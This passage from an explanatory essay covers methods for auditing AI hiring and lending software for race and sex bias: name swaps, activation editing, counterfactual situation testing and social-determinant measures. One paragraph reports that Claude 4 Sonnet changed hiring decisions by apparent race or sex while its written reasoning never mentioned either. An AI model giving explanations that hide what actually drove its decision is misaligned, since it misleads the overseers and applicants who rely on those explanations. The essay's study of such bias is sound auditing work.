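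| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | The rest of the application | No reliable difference in any of 36 planned comparisons |
| Chen and Xiao | A paragraph on community activities and interests | The rest of the résumé, with no name and with English as the only language | Suitability scores differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100 |

In Gao and colleagues' audit, the models usually gave both applicants in a pair the same answer. The 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced only the applicant with the white name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues conclude that bias reversed direction between generations of models, but they tested only one model from before 2024, so this is weak evidence about older models in general.

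An auditor who holds everything else fixed still has to choose what the rest of the file contains. Karvonen and Marks first gave the models only a résumé and instructions that included a warning against discrimination, and found little difference in how they treated Black and white names. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, one model's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and returned with instructions to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

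Both candidates faced the same employer in each of these comparisons, so each gap is an all-else-equal effect. But the effect for a given model varied with the setting, so an audit in one setting is weak evidence about another. An employer who buys a language model should therefore test it with the instructions that recruiters will use.

The models' explanations didn't help find the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

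### Names, colleges and other cues

Changing a name may change more than apparent race. *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports that two language models, shown only names, rated Hispanic names as those of foreign-born people 70 and 100 percent of the time, compared with at most 10 percent for Black and white names. An auditor who wants to isolate ethnicity will see this association as a confound, though Leavitt would still count the result as an effect of ethnicity.

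Different cues for the same group can give different results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, records of earlier conversations and explicit labels such as "Black male". *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. Even if an audit finds no response to names, the system may still respond to the way an applicant writes.

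Removing names from résumés leaves other cues to an applicant's background, such as activities and interests. Chen and Xiao varied only these details, using Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese versions. When they prompted the models to guess each applicant's background, the guesses matched the intended group about 76 percent of the time. The guesses were always right when the cues were obvious, and right between 9 and 69 percent of the time, depending on the model, when the cues were faint. Yet the suitability scores hardly differed between versions. So even when a model can infer an applicant's background, that background may make no noticeable difference to its scores.

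Karvonen and Marks tested a change much like one an auditor might make to Derek Mobley's résumé. They added membership in a college alumni network to résumés without names. Some résumés listed the network of Morehouse or Howard, which are historically Black, and others listed that of Emory or Georgetown, which are mostly white colleges in the same cities and of roughly similar standing. The models favored the candidates from the Black colleges. Mobley alleges the opposite bias in Workday's software, which Karvonen and Marks did not test.

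They then tried to find out whether the models were responding to race or to something else about the colleges, such as prestige. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks took a separate set of short invented scenarios and calculated the average activations for those about Black people and for those about white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction u, along which the model's activations tend to differ by race. They then edited each activation v as the model read a résumé:

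v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − m)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u, and m is the midpoint between the two groups. If the averages for the two groups were at positions 2 and 6, for example, the edit would move every activation to position 4. They did the same for gender.

After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also shrank the gap between colleges, even though the scenarios used to find the direction had signaled race through names, pronouns and explicit labels rather than colleges. Karvonen and Marks consider this result their best evidence that the models were responding to race when they favored Morehouse graduates.

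This experiment keeps the résumé the same and changes only the model's internal response to it. It is the closest counterpart in software to Greiner and Rubin's idea of changing a decision-maker's perception, and it has a similar weakness, because the direction may include whatever else the model associates with Black and white people. The result also fits more than one account of race, since a thin constructionist can say that the model inferred the applicant's race from the college, while a thick constructionist can say that it responded to one of the things that make up race.

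### How the format of a test affects the result

Vohra and Ravikiran found that the form of the question can matter as much as the applicant's name. They asked models to rate applications one at a time, to accept or reject them, and to rank four at once. In the rankings, the candidate listed first gained an average of 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to any they measured for race or sex.

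When four applications differed in only one detail, whether the name, a hobby or the neighborhood, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterward what such a request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness. These ties are therefore weak evidence of what the models would do with real applicants, whose applications are never identical. So Vohra and Ravikiran also ran disguised rankings, in which the applications varied in quality and each race appeared equally often at each level of quality.

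Forcing a model to choose can create a disparity. Chen and Xiao had models compare résumés in pairs and did not allow ties. The resulting selection rates had a ratio of 0.39, which would look like a severe violation of the four-fifths rule. But most models had tended to pick whichever résumé came first, or the one with more content. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, most models called almost every pair a tie, and the disparity vanished.

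Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made an error when checking the wording of the questions. Under one wording, Black names seemed to receive ratings 0.32 points lower than white names, but the researchers had accidentally put the two groups of names on different applications. When they used the same applications for both groups, the difference was 0.01. An auditor may have good reason to let qualifications differ between groups as they do in the world, but that would not justify this difference, which came from how the researchers had assigned the applications.

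### Counterfactual situation testing

When software reads no names, an auditor can change the facts that it does read. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, describe a bank that refuses a loan to a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048. In ordinary situation testing, the auditor compares how often the bank refused women and men with about the same salary and balance as hers. Alvarez and Ruggieri think this is unfair to her, because being a woman may have lowered both figures. They use a causal model to estimate that as a man she would have had a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852, and they compare her with men who have about that salary and balance.

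The procedure has five steps:

1. Calculate the woman's male counterfactual by the steps used for counterfactual fairness. In this model, being a woman lowers a person's salary by $15,000 on average. It lowers the balance through the lower salary and by a further $1,200 on average.
2. Find the k women most similar to her. To measure the distance between two people, divide the difference in each trait by that trait's range in the data, then average the results.
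3. Find the k men most similar to her male counterfactual.
4. Subtract the men's refusal rate from the women's: Δp = p_women − p_men.
5. Check whether chance could explain the difference, by calculating the lower limit Δp − 1.645 × √{[p_women(1 − p_women) + p_men(1 − p_men)] / k}. A limit above zero makes the case statistically significant.

If the bank refused 14 of the 15 women and 1 of the 15 men, Δp would be 0.87 and the lower limit about 0.72. Ordinary situation testing differs only in the third step, where the auditor looks for men similar to the woman herself.

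Alvarez and Ruggieri tried both methods, with the formula above, on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. With groups of 15, ordinary situation testing found 55 cases of possible discrimination. The counterfactual version found the same 55 cases plus 233 more. The table gives the averages for the additional cases.

| Comparison group | Salary | Balance | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
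| Women similar to the applicant | $86,332 | $24,734 | 92% |
| Men similar to the applicant | $85,911 | $24,790 | 99% |
| Men similar to her male counterfactual | $96,898 | $28,677 | 5% |

The ordinary test misses these cases because the bank applies one formula to everyone, and so refuses men with the same money too.

The woman in the original example is not one of the 288, at least under this formula. Her total is $70,240 and her male counterfactual's is $120,056, so the bank would refuse both, along with the men most like him. Her case still shows how the method picks a comparison.

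The counterfactual method doesn't always find more cases than the ordinary one. Alvarez and Ruggieri also applied an invented admissions rule to the survey of 21,790 law students that Kusner and colleagues had used. With groups of 15, the counterfactual method found 256 cases by race and the ordinary one found 33. By sex, the counterfactual method found 78 and the ordinary one found 77, but more of the ordinary method's cases were statistically significant (57 against 43).

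Finding more cases also doesn't prove that a test is better, since nobody has an independent record of which applicants suffered discrimination. In the simulation, Alvarez and Ruggieri built in a disadvantage for women and gave the method the correct causal model. They also count cases by how the bank treated similar people, so a woman can count as a case even if she got her loan. They describe the results as preliminary evidence, which a bank could answer by showing that it needs to consider salary and savings.

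### Effects or constituents

Alvarez and Ruggieri say that critics of causal tests, including Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, overlook that a counterfactual from a correct causal model already includes the changes a different sex would have made to a person's other traits. This is a good reply to Kasirzadeh and Smart, who assumed that those traits stay fixed, but it does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who object to drawing an arrow from sex to salary in the first place.

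Suppose an auditor accepts their objection, deletes the arrow and describes lower pay as part of women's social position. If she still compares each woman with the same 15 men, the audit's numbers stay the same and only her description of the result changes. She would say that the bank treats two social positions unequally, while Alvarez and Ruggieri would say that it passes on an effect of sex. The wording could matter in court, because it affects whether the bank seems to be acting on sex or on something correlated with it.

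The result of an audit can change if the two accounts lead to different comparisons. A causal model holds a person's background variables fixed, so the counterfactual for a low-paid woman is a fairly low-paid man. A description of women's social position gives no rule for finding her counterpart, so an auditor might compare typical members of each group instead. The average woman in the simulation has a salary of about $85,000 and a balance of $24,300, for a weighted total of $206,500, and would be refused. The average man has a salary of $100,000 and a balance of $30,000, for a weighted total of $250,000, and would be approved. This comparison counts against the bank, but comparing the woman who earns $35,000 with her own counterfactual does not.

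The accounts can also disagree about which traits should change. A person's race and neighborhood may be associated because of a shared history, without the person's own race causing them to live there. A causal counterfactual then keeps the neighborhood fixed. Someone who thinks that segregated housing is part of race could change the neighborhood too, and would get a different answer from any lender that uses postcodes.

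### Two applicants in skirts

Mossé and colleagues imagine an in-person audit in which a man and a woman apply for the same job with similar résumés and give the same interview answers. Both wear makeup and a skirt. A defender of this design might say it isolates gender because everything else is equal, while a critic might say clothing is part of gender, so the man should dress as men usually do.

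Invented figures for one employer show what depends on the choice.

| | Suit, no makeup | Skirt and makeup |
|---|---|---|
| Share of men who get an offer | 50% | 20% |
| Share of women who get an offer | 50% | 50% |

Three auditors test an employer who treats men and women alike unless a man breaks a rule about how men should dress. The first dresses both applicants in skirts and finds a gap of 30 percentage points against men. The second puts the man in a suit and the woman in a skirt, and the third puts both in suits. Neither of them finds a gap, but all three have measured something real about the employer.

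If the auditor who chose skirts for both used a single causal model, she would have to represent clothing as separate from gender. That would be odd, since she chose skirts because a skirt means something different on a man. Mossé and colleagues' two-level approach instead lets her hold part of gender fixed, on the ground that a man in a skirt deserves the same treatment as a woman in one. They also suggest that a model of gender could have four values, for men and women who do and do not conform to such norms. In the table, this would avoid averaging two groups of men whom the employer treats very differently.

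Suppose a hiring program marks down anyone who has taken two years off to look after a child. If an auditor compares a man and a woman who have both taken this break, the program will treat them alike. The comparison can test whether the program forgives such breaks in mothers but not in fathers. The auditor can't conclude from it that the program is harmless to women, because women take far more of these breaks.

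### Measuring conditions instead of categories

Some researchers would rather examine the conditions in which people live than decide what belongs to race or sex. Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, propose that auditors measure "social determinants" such as school funding or pollution. A variable counts as a social determinant if it meets three conditions:

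1. It describes a setting that people share, such as a neighborhood, and not an individual.
2. It varies between settings largely because of social forces, such as public investment.
3. If it is an average over a group of people, nobody drew the group's boundaries using the characteristic in question.

An applicant's race does not meet the first condition. School funding per pupil in a zip code area meets all three. A zip code does not meet the second because it is only a label. Tang and colleagues write that "one cannot improve a zip code", though one can improve the schools in it. The racial composition of a zip code area meets the conditions because the area's boundaries follow postal routes, but the racial composition of a historically redlined district does not meet the third because officials drew those districts by race.

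Under this proposal, an auditor of lending software would compare applicants from areas with well-funded schools to those from areas with poorly funded schools, in addition to comparing Black and white applicants. Racial averages can hide who is worst off, because two Black women can live in very different conditions while Black and white neighbors live in similar ones. Tang and colleagues warn that correcting for race alone may create new injustice. In their model of college admissions, students' preparation depends on whether they come from a rich or a poor region, and race makes no further difference once the region is known. A preference for minority applicants could then mainly help those from the rich region, partly at the expense of non-minority applicants from the poor region.

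The proposal is useful because it points to conditions that a government could change, but it can't replace tests for race discrimination. If a program marks down everyone named Jamal, wherever they live, a comparison of neighborhoods may not detect the discrimination. The proposal also doesn't avoid the dispute about what race is. Tang and colleagues define race as an "intrinsic attribute of the individual" and school funding as something outside it, a boundary that thick constructionists reject.

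### What an auditor would have to state

Since all these choices affect the result, an auditor should state her account of the category, what she varied, what she held fixed and why, and what she could not rule out. The table shows what she might report for two audits of hiring software like that in Mobley's lawsuit.

| | Changing only the name | Changing the name and the college |
|---|---|---|
| Account of race | Race is looks and ancestry, and a name is a signal of it. | Social facts, including segregated education, are part of race. |
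| What varies | A distinctively Black or white name | The name, and Morehouse or a mostly white college of similar standing |
| What stays fixed, and why | College, grades, past jobs and address, because employers may rely on them | Grades and past jobs, because they bear on the work, and address, so that the test concerns education |
| What a null result leaves open | The software may mark down graduates of Black colleges. | The software may mark down applicants from Black neighborhoods. |

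The first two rows don't have to go together. A thick constructionist could run the name-only audit, but she would have to explain why Black and white graduates of the same college are the right people to compare.

An auditor should justify holding a trait fixed for the specific decision she is auditing. Past jobs may be a fair basis for choosing an engineer but a poor one for choosing a trainee. If she thinks an employer may use arrest records only when the offense is relevant to the job, she should hold fixed only the records of relevant offenses.

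An auditor who finds no gap should be especially careful to report which comparisons she left out and how large a gap her test could have missed. Suppose she tests 400 applications with Black names and 400 different ones with white names, and the software accepts about half of each. Chance could easily produce a gap of up to 7 percentage points, so she can't exclude a real gap of 3 points. Using the same applications for both groups would make the test more sensitive.

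Vohra and Ravikiran usefully planted disparities of known size in some of their data to test whether their analysis would recover them. The analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably tell one of 0.10 from zero. They could rule out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study for the hiring rankings, but not for the lending or emergency care rankings. They warn readers not to treat the results as a certificate of fairness.

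Mossé and colleagues mention two further limits. Gaps too small for an audit to detect can add up over a career. A test of résumé screening also does not measure what happens at the interview, where a manager may treat candidates unfairly even if the software scored their résumés fairly.

### The cost of stating all this

Two auditors can state their assumptions honestly and still report different results for the same software. A bank that wanted a clean report could commission an audit that changes only the entry for sex, which would find a gap of zero. An auditor who used the counterfactual method would report 288 possible cases of discrimination, or about 17 percent of the women. Auditors who don't state their assumptions have the same discretion, but when the assumptions are public, a vendor can look for an auditor whose views suit its product.

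The results are also harder to compare than the ratios New York City requires. If one auditor holds colleges fixed and another does not, an employer can't use their figures to choose between vendors. Regulators could reduce both problems by requiring one standard comparison in every report and letting auditors add others. They could also require auditors to register their choices before seeing any results, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with their 36 comparisons.

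Neither measure would help a plaintiff much in court. In the Harvard case, two economists reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about a single control variable. An expert who presents a full account of race, with a reason for each trait she holds fixed, gives the other side many more points to dispute. Counterfactual situation testing is especially vulnerable to this because it needs a causal model of how sex or race affects people's lives. Alvarez and Ruggieri expect the people involved to agree on a model, but a bank and a woman suing it have strong reasons not to. Auditors will keep preferring comparisons that hold everything else fixed, Alvarez and Ruggieri predict, because these are easier to justify. A plaintiff like Mobley might therefore do best to start by varying the name, and to vary the college too only if he can persuade a judge that it should change.
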